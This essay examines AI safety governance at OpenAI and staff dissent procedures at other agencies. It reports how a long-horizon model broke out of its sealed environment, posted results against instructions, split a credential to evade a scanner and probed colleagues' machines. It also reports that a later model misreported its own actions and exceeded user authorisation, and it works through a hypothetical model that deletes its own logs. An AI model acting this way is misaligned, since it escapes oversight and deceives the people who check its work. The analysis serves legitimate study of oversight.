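OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes an incident with a model trained to work on one problem for very long periods. OpenAI had given some of its staff access to the model that spring. Staff had it take part in an exercise in training a small language model efficiently, and told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system. The exercise's public instructions were to post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sealed environment and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it.

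On another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private answers. A scanner blocked it for including an access credential in its code, so it split the credential in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the code ran. It wrote openly that this was to get around the scanner.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and staff judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried and failed to enter some belonging to other employees. An outsider might have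 rated the severity of that case differently. OpenAI then restored limited access.

The account doesn't say who first raised the problem, who ordered the pause, who ended it or how long it lasted. It does show that internal evidence alone was enough to withdraw a model from its users. Other OpenAI staff apparently didn't apply that lesson in the cybersecurity tests that summer, when they let agents continue after finding the agents' message board.

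OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported on 29 September that the company had dropped the plan after internal tests. The model sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the company did not identify.

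Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the decision to cancel the model was a trade-off. The new model was better at finishing difficult tasks, but a model that pushes through obstacles may also ignore the limits set for it. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reported that OpenAI intends to investigate the cause and hopes to build later models on the same base. Jain explained the decision but may not have made it. It isn't clear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, whether Altman approved it, or which researcher first objected.

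The timing also makes the decision harder to interpret. By late September OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face breach, a pause in training and a Senate inquiry, so releasing a model that misreports its own actions would have been unusually embarrassing. The same test results might not have stopped a launch a year earlier.

### The Tumbler Ridge referral

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, six of them at a secondary school. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the lawsuits that followed. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but the company did not tell the police. She opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

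After the attack, OpenAI said that it contacted the police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that the account had not met this threshold. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the company's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. Complaints filed in September also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators.

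Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision or that the investigators report to him. He also denied that politics or public relations played a part. The statement NPR quotes does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral. British Columbia's complaint blames Altman and other leaders for overruling staff, but Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the complaint relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. So a disagreement among staff is plausible, but who settled it is disputed.

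The two sides may also have been answering different questions. The investigators allegedly found the threat credible, but OpenAI's rule also required it to be imminent, and an attack eight months away isn't imminent in any ordinary sense. Someone could have applied the rule correctly and still missed a future killer, because the rule excluded early warnings by design.

#### What the staff could have known

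British Columbia argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). Perhaps it could have, but the reviewers in June 2025 didn't know which of the people writing about guns would go on to kill.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 accounts that look as alarming as this one, two belong to people who will carry out an attack. If a police visit prevents half of such attacks, reporting all 1,000 accounts prevents one attack and exposes 998 people who would never have hurt anyone. Many readers would accept that. But if only one account in 50,000 belongs to a future attacker, preventing one attack takes 100,000 reports. OpenAI is in a much better position than outsiders to estimate the real figures.

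Caio Machado, a researcher at Harvard, argues in CIVICUS Lens' *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026) that the needless reports matter because people who discuss violence may be writing fiction or describing a fear, and automated systems may flag some groups unfairly. He recommends that trained threat assessors judge the ambiguous cases. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI had such assessors and didn't follow their advice.

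#### Changes and lawsuits

OpenAI has since said that it would report the same activity under its revised criteria. It made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 and has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. The new criteria show that OpenAI chose its threshold and could have set it lower, but they don't prove that the old decision was unreasonable, since companies often become more cautious after a disaster. Machado points out that the company could raise the threshold again, and that one can learn little from the number of referrals about missed threats or wrongly reported users.

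Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reported that Altman has apologised for not alerting the authorities. The families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 people who were present at the shooting filed complaints on 2 September. British Columbia sued on 21 September, seeking money for the town's recovery and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. By late November, OpenAI faced 38 lawsuits over the shooting in US federal court. The province had obtained the chat logs only by suing, and OpenAI was challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents.

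### Why staff prevailed in some cases and not others

A written threshold doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had a rule for contacting the police, and that rule was its reason for not contacting them. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had missed a safety "bar", but the company hasn't published where that bar was. Depending on where a threshold is set, staff can use it to resist an executive who wants to launch, or an executive can use it to turn down staff who want to act.

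Having a named owner doesn't obviously explain it either, because outsiders can't identify who decided in any of the three cases. Naming one would still help. Much of the litigation over Tumbler Ridge concerns who overruled whom, and OpenAI could have made that much easier to establish by publishing who was responsible for referrals.

The disruption caused by delay could explain most of these decisions, but not the one about Tumbler Ridge. Pausing the long-horizon model affected few users. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was more disruptive, but OpenAI could keep selling the previous model. Avoiding delay could also explain why executives refused to slow down tests for the two employees who had emailed them about monitoring. In the Tumbler Ridge case, calling the police would have delayed no product and cost almost nothing. The drawback was a loss of privacy, mainly for thousands of other users if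 OpenAI applied the same standard to them.

The kind of evidence available fits all three cases better. With the long-horizon model, staff had records of what it had already done and could replay the situations. With GPT-6.1 Astra, they could compare two models on the same tests. The investigators in 2025 had to predict what a stranger would do from what she had typed, and nobody could rerun the situation to check. A company can also easily undo a pause on a model, but it can't take back a report to the police.

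Three cases from one company can't settle this, especially since OpenAI chose to disclose the long-horizon pause and discuss the shelving, while the referral dispute came out through leaks and lawsuits. If staff lost other arguments that never became public, measurable evidence may be less persuasive than it looks here. Still, the cases suggest how the tester could use her nine days. She could run the previous model's filter on the same Portuguese requests and, if it blocked 90%, show the Safety Advisory Group that the new one is worse. She could also ask for something easy to reverse, such as launching without Portuguese for a month while the team repairs the filter.

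## Mediating between safety staff and leadership

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model in six working days, before one of its safety tests is finished. The test measures how often the model deletes the logs of its own actions during long tasks. The safety team has done 100 of the 600 planned runs, and the model hasn't deleted any logs in them. At 50 runs a day, the other 500 will take ten working days. The researcher in charge of the test wants to postpone the launch, but the product lead thinks 100 clean runs are enough.

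The two of them may disagree about the date because they disagree about the facts, the probability of harm, how much risk is acceptable, or who has the right to decide. A mediator can help a lot with some of these disagreements and very little with others.

### What the two sides disagree about

Disagreements about facts are the easiest to mediate. The product lead may believe that the safety team added the extra 500 runs last week, when the plan included them from the start. The researcher may not know that another team has idle machines. If the two have stopped listening to each other, someone who gets them to read the same plan can save days of argument.

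Probability is harder. Both accept that the model passed 100 runs, but they may disagree about what this implies. If a model deletes its logs in a fraction *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A common convention is to rule out any *p* that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that survives comes from

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

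So after 100 clean runs the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 600 it could be as high as about 0.5%. The researcher is right that finishing the test would teach them something. A mediator doesn't have to do this calculation, but she can ask both sides to write down their estimates and say which results would change their minds. Both sides also have to estimate how much harm a deleted log would do in real use, and experts may still disagree about that after long, patient discussion.

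The two may also want different limits. The product lead might accept a 3% rate because the company keeps a second copy of the logs, while the researcher wants it below 0.5%. More runs won't settle that. A mediator can discover that this is the real disagreement and look for a plan that satisfies both, but shouldn't propose 1.75% just because it is halfway. If no plan satisfies both, somebody with authority has to set the limit.

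A dispute over who has the right to decide also needs a ruling. If the company's rules assign the decision to an internal committee, a mediator can point this out. If the rules don't assign it to anyone, the chief executive or the board has to do so, because an agreement between a researcher and a product lead wouldn't bind anyone else.

### Insider-partial and outsider-neutral mediators

Wehr and Lederach (1991) studied the Esquipulas process, the Central American peace talks of the late 1980s, and found that mediation in Nicaragua depended heavily on *confianza*, or personal trust. They called the people who had it "insider-partials", because they came from within the conflict and had ties to those involved. Western training, by contrast, usually teaches mediators to be neutral and keep their distance. At the 1988 ceasefire talks in Sapoá, the Sandinista government and the Contra rebels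 both accepted Cardinal Miguel Obando y Bravo as a witness, although he had openly criticised the government for years. The other witness, the secretary general of the Organization of American States, was closer to what Wehr and Lederach call an "outsider-neutral".

People trust an outsider-neutral mediator because she has no stake in the outcome. But she may not understand the dispute well enough to notice when one side is misleading her, and she won't be there later if the agreement fails. People trust an insider-partial because they know her, including her biases, and because she will have to live with the outcome. She fails when one side decides that she is too close to the other. *Regional Organisations and International Mediation* discusses this problem in ECOWAS, a group of West African states that tried to settle wars in its own region. In Liberia, the rebel leader Charles Taylor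 regarded the group's Nigerian-led peacekeepers as enemies, and his men fought them.

At an AI developer, an insider-partial mediator might be a respected engineer who used to test models and now works on products. She would immediately understand why the 500 runs matter and the consequences of a delay. A professional mediator from outside might spend most of the six days learning this. But Roepstorff and Bernhard point out in *Insider Mediation in Peace Processes* (2013) that it is often unclear who counts as an insider. Executives may see the engineer as one of the safety people, while her old team may think she has changed sides.

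The analogy with peace talks is weak in two ways. First, a developer's leadership employs both the researcher and the mediator, whereas the Nicaraguan government employed neither the rebels nor the cardinal. If the talks fail, leadership can launch anyway, so it has less reason to compromise, and the mediator may worry about her own job. Second, the people who would suffer from a bad launch are mostly users and members of the public, who take no part in the talks, so an agreement that satisfies the researcher and the product lead could still be bad for everyone else.

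A company could reduce the first problem by letting the board appoint the mediator for a fixed term and giving safety staff a veto over the choice, but that wouldn't help the public. I think a more modest observation carries over best, which is that staff may trust someone with known loyalties more than an HR officer who claims to have none.

### The organisational ombuds

An organisational ombuds helps staff resolve concerns informally, working independently, impartially and in confidence. She is usually an employee, but the International Ombuds Association's standards are meant to keep her as neutral as an employee can be. Under those standards, she reports to the highest level of the organisation and holds no other position that could compromise her independence. At an AI developer, she should probably report to the board, because staff may be in dispute with the chief executive.

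An ombuds can listen to the researcher, explain the reporting channels, carry messages to the product lead and arrange a meeting. She can also tell leadership about patterns without naming anyone. If three teams separately told her about small oddities in the same test, she might be the only person who knew about all three reports.

She can't order a delay. The University of California's declaration of best practices for its ombuds offices sets limits on formal investigations, advocacy for one side, ruling on disputes and receiving notice on the university's behalf. The last limit matters because telling an ombuds about a danger generally doesn't count as telling the organisation. It might not count as a protected disclosure under California's SB 53 either, since an ombuds normally has no authority over the employee and no power to investigate or fix the problem. A good ombuds would tell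 the researcher this in their first conversation.

Confidentiality can also prevent early warning. An older code of ethics from the International Ombudsman Association lets an ombuds break a confidence without permission only where there appears to be an "imminent risk of serious harm". The risk that a model might delete its logs after launch probably doesn't meet that test. If the researcher refused permission, the ombuds might be unable to tell anyone who could act on the danger.

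The law doesn't always protect these confidences. In 1997 a US federal appeals court refused to recognise a privilege for conversations with a company ombuds. On 9 February 2026 the American Bar Association urged states to pass a model law on ombuds practice, according to the International Ombuds Association.

Good evidence about outcomes is scarce, partly because confidential, informal work leaves few records. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommended that the agency appoint an ombuds to help resolve technical disagreements. NASA, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug company Pfizer already had one. Harrison thought an ombuds would probably lead to more creative and positive resolutions, but this was a prediction rather than a measured result.

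It is unclear whether any AI developer has an ombuds. OpenAI and Anthropic don't list one among the channels in their published policies, and outsiders can't check the private policies of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### The NRC's Differing Professional Opinion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian nuclear power, and its staff can formally contest its technical decisions. A management directive describes the procedure (NRC, 2023). Staff can file a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) to challenge a position the agency has already adopted. If they disagree with a draft, they use a separate non-concurrence process.

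An employee normally has to discuss the matter with managers first. She then files a form that describes the agency's position, her own view, the consequences of ignoring it and some alternatives. She can propose reviewers. The process doesn't accept anonymous submissions, but a manager can file for her if she wants to stay unnamed.

Under the 2023 directive, a programme manager had ten business days to screen the form and ten more to try "rapid resolution", a short attempt at mediation that usually brought the employee and the decision maker together. If it failed, the agency had ten days to set up a panel, normally of three people, one of them from the employee's own list. The chair usually came from another office, and no member could have authority over the employee. The panel then had 75 days to agree with the employee on a written summary of the issues, review them and report. The head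 of the office that produced the disputed document had 30 days to decide and explain why. These targets add up to 135 business days, or about six months.

The panel only advises the office head, who is often defending their own office's work and can reject the panel's conclusions. The employee then has 15 business days to appeal to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. The target for deciding an appeal was 77 business days, and nobody inside the agency can overturn that decision. Contractors can file a differing professional opinion but can't appeal.

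Filing a DPO doesn't suspend the disputed decision, though managers can act at once if the danger looks immediate. The employee still has to carry out any tasks that follow from the decision. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case where this mattered at Palo Verde, a nuclear plant in Arizona. After an emergency generator exploded during a test, the NRC let the reactor keep running for up to 62 days with only one such generator. Staff filed DPOs against the approvals, but even a review that met the 135-day target set later would have ended about four months after the 62 days ran out.

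In March 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission cut its target for reviewing a differing professional opinion (DPO) to between 11 and 21 business days. Its new target for non-concurrences, which had typically taken 59 days, is 11 to 15. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reported that two pilot cases took 7.5 days on average, but two cases are too few to show whether the faster reviews are as thorough. Reviewers now work only on the case until they finish, and the agency uses a screening tool to assign more resources to issues that matter more for safety. The change followed pressure from Congress and the White House for faster licensing, so the agency may have wanted to remove obstacles as well as hear dissent sooner.

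#### Use and retaliation

Staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or fewer, while the agency makes thousands of decisions. The directive bans reprisals and tells managers not to let a DPO count against anyone in a performance review. But Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) described a survey of people who had used the procedures, in which three quarters reported poor performance reviews after objecting. 63% felt excluded from work activities, 25% thought they had missed promotions, and only 32% said that the agency had fully considered their views.

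These accounts are self-reported, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews. In survey results published in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chillin' at the NRC*, nearly a fifth of the workforce expected that filing a DPO would harm their careers.

A later internal study, released with NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), concluded that perceived reprisal might keep staff quiet, but that the data didn't conclusively show reprisal was pervasive. Lochbaum's *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (2018) reads the same study much more critically. Both agree that staff were afraid. The public can't check how the people who filed objections answered the study's survey, because they were so few that the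 NRC removed the figures to protect their identities. An AI developer with a small safety team would have the same difficulty publishing its own figures.

### NASA's separate technical authority

NASA's procedure owes much to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, which broke apart while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board. During the flight, engineers had worried about damage from a piece of foam, but managers declined to get images of the damage. NASA (2013) traces both its protection for dissent and its "technical authority" to the accident investigation's findings.

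At NASA, technical authorities are officials responsible for engineering, safety or crew health. They and the managers responsible for a project's budget and schedule have separate lines of command up to the agency's head, the Administrator. When a technical authority gives a direction about one of its own requirements, the project must follow it or take the dispute higher, according to NASA's *Waiver FAQs*. A safety official can therefore insist on a test without first persuading the manager responsible for the launch.

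Anyone on a NASA project can also use the *Dissenting Opinion Process* if their objection has a sound rationale, they think it is important enough for higher managers to review, and they ask for the formal process. "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" isn't enough. NASA renamed the procedure Formal Dissent in 2020.

NASA's project rules ask the two sides of a dispute to write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their competing positions and their recommendations. Managers at the next level up in both lines of command then consider it. Writing the document helps mediate the dispute because the two sides have to separate their factual disagreements from the rest before anyone decides. In urgent cases they can present the dispute orally. A dissenter who is still unhappy can appeal level by level to the Administrator (NASA, *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority*,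 2023). NASA's definition of formal dissent calls for a "timely" review but sets no number of days, and it rules out retribution for raising a dissent.

NASA believes dissent has improved many of its decisions, but it doesn't appear to publish counts of dissents, outcomes or complaints of retaliation. When Harrison compared agencies, NASA measured its dissent process only through staff survey questions.

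### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The US State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, so that diplomats could object to foreign policy without going through their ambassadors. Under the rules in force in the early 2020s, a diplomat sends a message to the Policy Planning Staff, a small office that advises the Secretary of State. That office shares it with senior officials, acknowledges it within two working days and normally sends a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals but provide no independent panel or appeal.

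*Stifling Dissent*, a comparison of federal agencies by the watchdog group POGO, distinguishes procedures that make sure leaders hear a dissent from those that try to resolve it. The State Department's Dissent Channel mainly does the first. That makes some sense, because an investigator can check whether a pump works but can't establish whether the United States should support a foreign government.

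In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken later said he had read the message and replied, and that some of its recommendations were already under way. Kabul fell 23 working days after the message, a week before even the shorter reply period would have ended. The channel worked as designed, because the warning reached the top quickly, but it's hard to tell how much difference the warning made.

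The protection has limits too. In 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, endorsed one of the earliest dissents, which objected to American silence about killings by Pakistan's army. The White House had him recalled. When about 1,000 diplomats signed a message against President Trump's travel ban in 2017, his press secretary told them to "get with the program" or leave. No one seems to publish regular figures on use, outcomes or retaliation.

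| | NRC's DPO | NASA's Formal Dissent | State's Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews it | A panel, usually of three, with one member from the dissenter's list | Managers in both lines of command | The Policy Planning Staff |
| Who decides | The head of the responsible office | The managers at that level | The department's leaders, if they choose to act |
| Target | 11–21 business days; 135 before March 2026 | "Timely" | 30–60 working days for a reply |
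| Appeal | Once, for employees only | Up to the Administrator | None |
| Effect on the disputed decision | Stays in force | A technical authority's direction on its own requirements binds the project unless higher managers change it | Stays in force |

### The unfinished test

The researcher first goes to an ombuds, six working days before the launch. With the researcher's permission, the ombuds talks to the product lead and learns about the idle machines, and that he objects only to the delay, not to the test. With these machines, the team can do 100 runs a day and finish the remaining 500 in five days, with a day to spare. As long as the model keeps passing, the two sides don't have to agree about acceptable risk. The ombuds also gets them to agree to ask for a ruling if it fails.

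On the second day, in run 240, the model deletes its logs. One deletion in 240 runs suggests a rate of about 0.4%, but by the same 5% convention the true rate could be as high as 2%. Even if all the remaining runs are clean, the upper limit will be about 0.8%, so finishing the test can no longer show that the rate is below the researcher's 0.5% threshold. The product lead still thinks anything below 3% is fine. The researcher and the product lead now agree on the facts and roughly on the probability, and the ombuds has done what she can.

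A non-concurrence would take at least 11 business days under the NRC's new targets, and even the pilots took longer than the four days that remain. If the researcher filed a DPO after the company approved the launch, customers could be using the model for two to four weeks before she got a decision. A message sent through a channel like the State Department's would get a reply in six to 12 weeks.

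NASA's system would suit her much better. If a safety authority had set the 0.5% limit, the product lead would have to meet it or persuade higher managers to change it. The launch would wait in the meantime, which would give him a good reason to want a quick hearing. For a company with release dates, whether a launch waits while a dissent is pending matters more than the number of days allowed for the dissent. An overcautious safety official could hold up a harmless launch, however, so the company would need senior people who could hear the dispute within a day or two.

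### Buried dangers and empty rituals

Critics of mediation worry that it turns a danger into something to bargain over. If a researcher wants 600 runs and the product lead wants 100, a mediator might get them to settle on 350. Both might feel heard even though neither has a reason to think 350 is enough. Since an ombuds keeps few records, the next researcher may never learn that anyone objected.

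A company can avoid much of this by limiting what the mediator may settle. The mediator can help with facts, resources and timing, but any change to a safety limit should go to whoever has the authority to make it, along with a written account of any remaining disagreement. The researcher should also be free to file a formal dissent at any point, including after an agreement. These measures don't help if the researcher gives in because she fears for her job, which is a good reason to let her bring a colleague.

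Formal dissent has the opposite problem, because it can produce a thorough record and change nothing. POGO found few public success stories. In Harrison's interviews, NRC managers and staff largely agreed that the agency would keep its procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal answer, though an employee who has just spent six months on a differing professional opinion (DPO) might see the process as an empty formality.

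However, public successes are probably a poor measure. A manager who expects a formal dissent may fix the problem before anyone files one, and nobody will count that as a success for the procedure. Written reasons also make a bad decision harder to defend later. At the FDA, officials who go against a reviewer's recommendation must explain why in a memo. In a comparison, Harrison attributes better survey results there to making dissent more visible.

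AI developers could copy some of this with little effort. OpenAI's published policy doesn't give staff a panel, a right to written reasons or an appeal. Having three reviewers, one of them named by the researcher, consider each dissent would take a few people several days of work, perhaps ten times a year if developers' staff dissented as rarely as the NRC's. A developer could publish how often the panel agreed with the dissenter and how often leadership then changed its decision, to show whether the reviews had any effect.

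## Trust, retaliation and the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

None of these procedures works if the researcher doesn't report the deleted logs. Before she does, she needs to believe that speaking won't ruin her and that somebody might act on what she says. The company also has to trust her to handle secrets properly, because her job requires seeing unreleased models, training methods and security holes that a competitor would pay for.

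A company's distrust of its staff and the staff's distrust of internal channels can make each other worse. A company that fears leaks will check phones and punish unapproved contacts, which makes staff more careful about what they say to anyone. Staff who doubt the internal channels take their worries to friends outside, which gives the company more reason to fear leaks. The argument that followed OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 was about both kinds of distrust.

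### Why employees stay silent

In *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 professionals in fields such as consulting and finance, and 85% recalled not raising something they thought important with a boss. Their reasons included fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer (30%), a belief that speaking up would change nothing (25%) and fear of punishment (about 23%). The sample is too small to rank these reasons, but much of the fear was about reputation, and a ban on retaliation doesn't stop colleagues from thinking less of someone who speaks up.

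Researchers often study this fear through "psychological safety", a team's shared belief that its members can admit a mistake or ask an awkward question without suffering for it. Amy Edmondson surveyed 51 teams at a manufacturing company in 1999 and found that the safer teams discussed errors and sought feedback more. In her earlier study of eight hospital units, detected medication error rates differed about tenfold between units, and the units with the most approachable managers recorded more errors. She concluded that staff in those units were probably more willing to report errors rather than worse at their jobs.

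Managers seem to have a large effect on whether employees speak up. In a study of 3,149 employees and 223 managers at a restaurant chain (Detert and Burris, 2007), employees who thought their manager was open to ideas spoke up more, largely because they felt safer. The link was strongest among the best performers. Studies like this are mostly observational, so some managers may seem open because their staff are confident.

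When the stakes are high, doubt that a report will lead to action may deter people more than fear of retaliation. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which protects federal employees from unfair treatment, surveyed more than 40,000 of them in 2010. They rated whether the agency would act on a report as more important than whether they would suffer for making it. Still, about a third of those who believed they had been identified as the source of a report said they had faced threats or reprisals. The figure is much higher in famous cases. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, and 82% of the named employee whistleblowers said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties changed. A sample like that leaves out people whose employers quietly thanked them.

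People's stated willingness to report wrongdoing is also a poor guide to whether they report it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) combined 26 samples totaling 18,781 people and found that personal and workplace characteristics predicted the intention to blow the whistle better than they predicted actual whistleblowing.

A rough calculation shows how fear and futility interact. Suppose the researcher would give $100,000 of her own money to prevent a bad launch, and thinks her report has a 10% chance of preventing it. Reporting is then worth $10,000 to her. If dismissal would cost her $2 million in pay and unvested shares, reporting is no longer worth it by this calculation once she thinks the chance of dismissal is above 0.5%. If the company convinced her that her report had a 20% chance of working, she could tolerate a 1% chance of dismissal. Many people speak up out of duty without doing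 this calculation, but a company that relies on duty is asking its staff to take a risk it could remove.

Evidence about AI developers' own staff is much thinner. No developer appears to have published a survey asking staff whether they trust its channels, so the best available evidence is how staff have behaved. In summer 2026, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition for slower AI development, according to the three dismissed researchers. Wang, one of the three, guessed that all the signatories together made up 8–10% of the staff of the leading developers. So before the dismissals, fear of criticising the industry in public was far from universal. But signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone, and it doesn't involve disclosing secrets.

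### OpenAI's record before 2026

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, said he had given up equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that the company had begun removing the harsher terms and had created an anonymous hotline.

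That July, OpenAI whistleblowers told the SEC that the company's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive. Senator Grassley then asked whether OpenAI was preventing staff from warning federal authorities (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff*, 2024). No SEC finding against OpenAI appears to be public.

The open letter by OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff had appeared in June, and Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) summarised it as a demand for more transparency and better protection. The signatories also asked developers to promise not to punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. This request conflicts directly with a company's need to keep secrets.

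OpenAI's best-known earlier dismissal also involved a disputed leak. In April 2024 the company fired researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking after an internal investigation, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner had worked on the team responsible for controlling future AI systems smarter than people.

Aschenbrenner later said that he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and shared it with the board, which annoyed the company's leaders. He said the alleged leak was a document about safety planning that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, reports his claims that such discussions were normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues confirmed this. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns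 he raised had not led to his departure. So both sides accept that he raised concerns and that OpenAI accused him of leaking, but they disagree about which of these led to his dismissal.

### The three dismissals

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang did work that required talking to people outside OpenAI. Korbak, who had previously worked at Anthropic, studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. He was also the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Balesni had helped found Apollo Research. At OpenAI, he tested models for misalignment and tried to get several companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Wang had led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

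They were also openly critical. Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

#### From the leak to the firings

The fullest account of what happened is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times. During the summer, Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt. Balesni then gave Greenblatt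 a copy without the company's secrets.

Meanwhile, METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs from the breach. Korbak talked to him on OpenAI's chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Korbak also argued inside the company that METR wouldn't get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property.

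On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report confused. Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source. In late September its security team interviewed the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. The investigators found on the phones that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically.

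About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026) dates this to two days after OpenAI signed the White House accord on outside auditors, which makes it 1 October. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Korbak later wrote that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building.

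#### What each side says

The table lists the reasons each researcher reports hearing, the researcher's answer and OpenAI's public comments. It draws on the researchers' letter and posts, the Journal's reporting and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story.

| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's answer | OpenAI's public comment |
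|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unapproved channels, including disappearing messages | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow the policies as they stood | Staff did not have approval to use Signal, but this was not the only reason |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups; disappearing messages | He shared no company secrets and kept his managers informed | The same comment about Signal |
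| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked | The access itself was not the problem |

In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, Wang describes a phone app that mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive at once and again asked for the access to end. If OpenAI had no problem with the access, its complaint must concern something else she did, but the company hasn't said publicly what.

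All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt specifically denies leaking to The Information. All three also say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI fired them because of their safety work.

Nobody appears to dispute that OpenAI investigated first, that Korbak was METR's contact, that some of the Signal messages disappeared, or that Wang opened an email meant for someone else. The dispute is about whether any of the three passed on secrets, whether the rules were clear at the time, and whether their opinions influenced the decision.

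#### The letter and OpenAI's reply

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. They asked OpenAI to:

- keep its promise to embed outside safety assessors;
- preserve the ability to monitor its most capable models;
- support open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, with clear rules for such contact.

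They didn't ask for their jobs back. They also mentioned a rumour that they had shared a board-level memo, and said that nobody at OpenAI had ever raised this with them.

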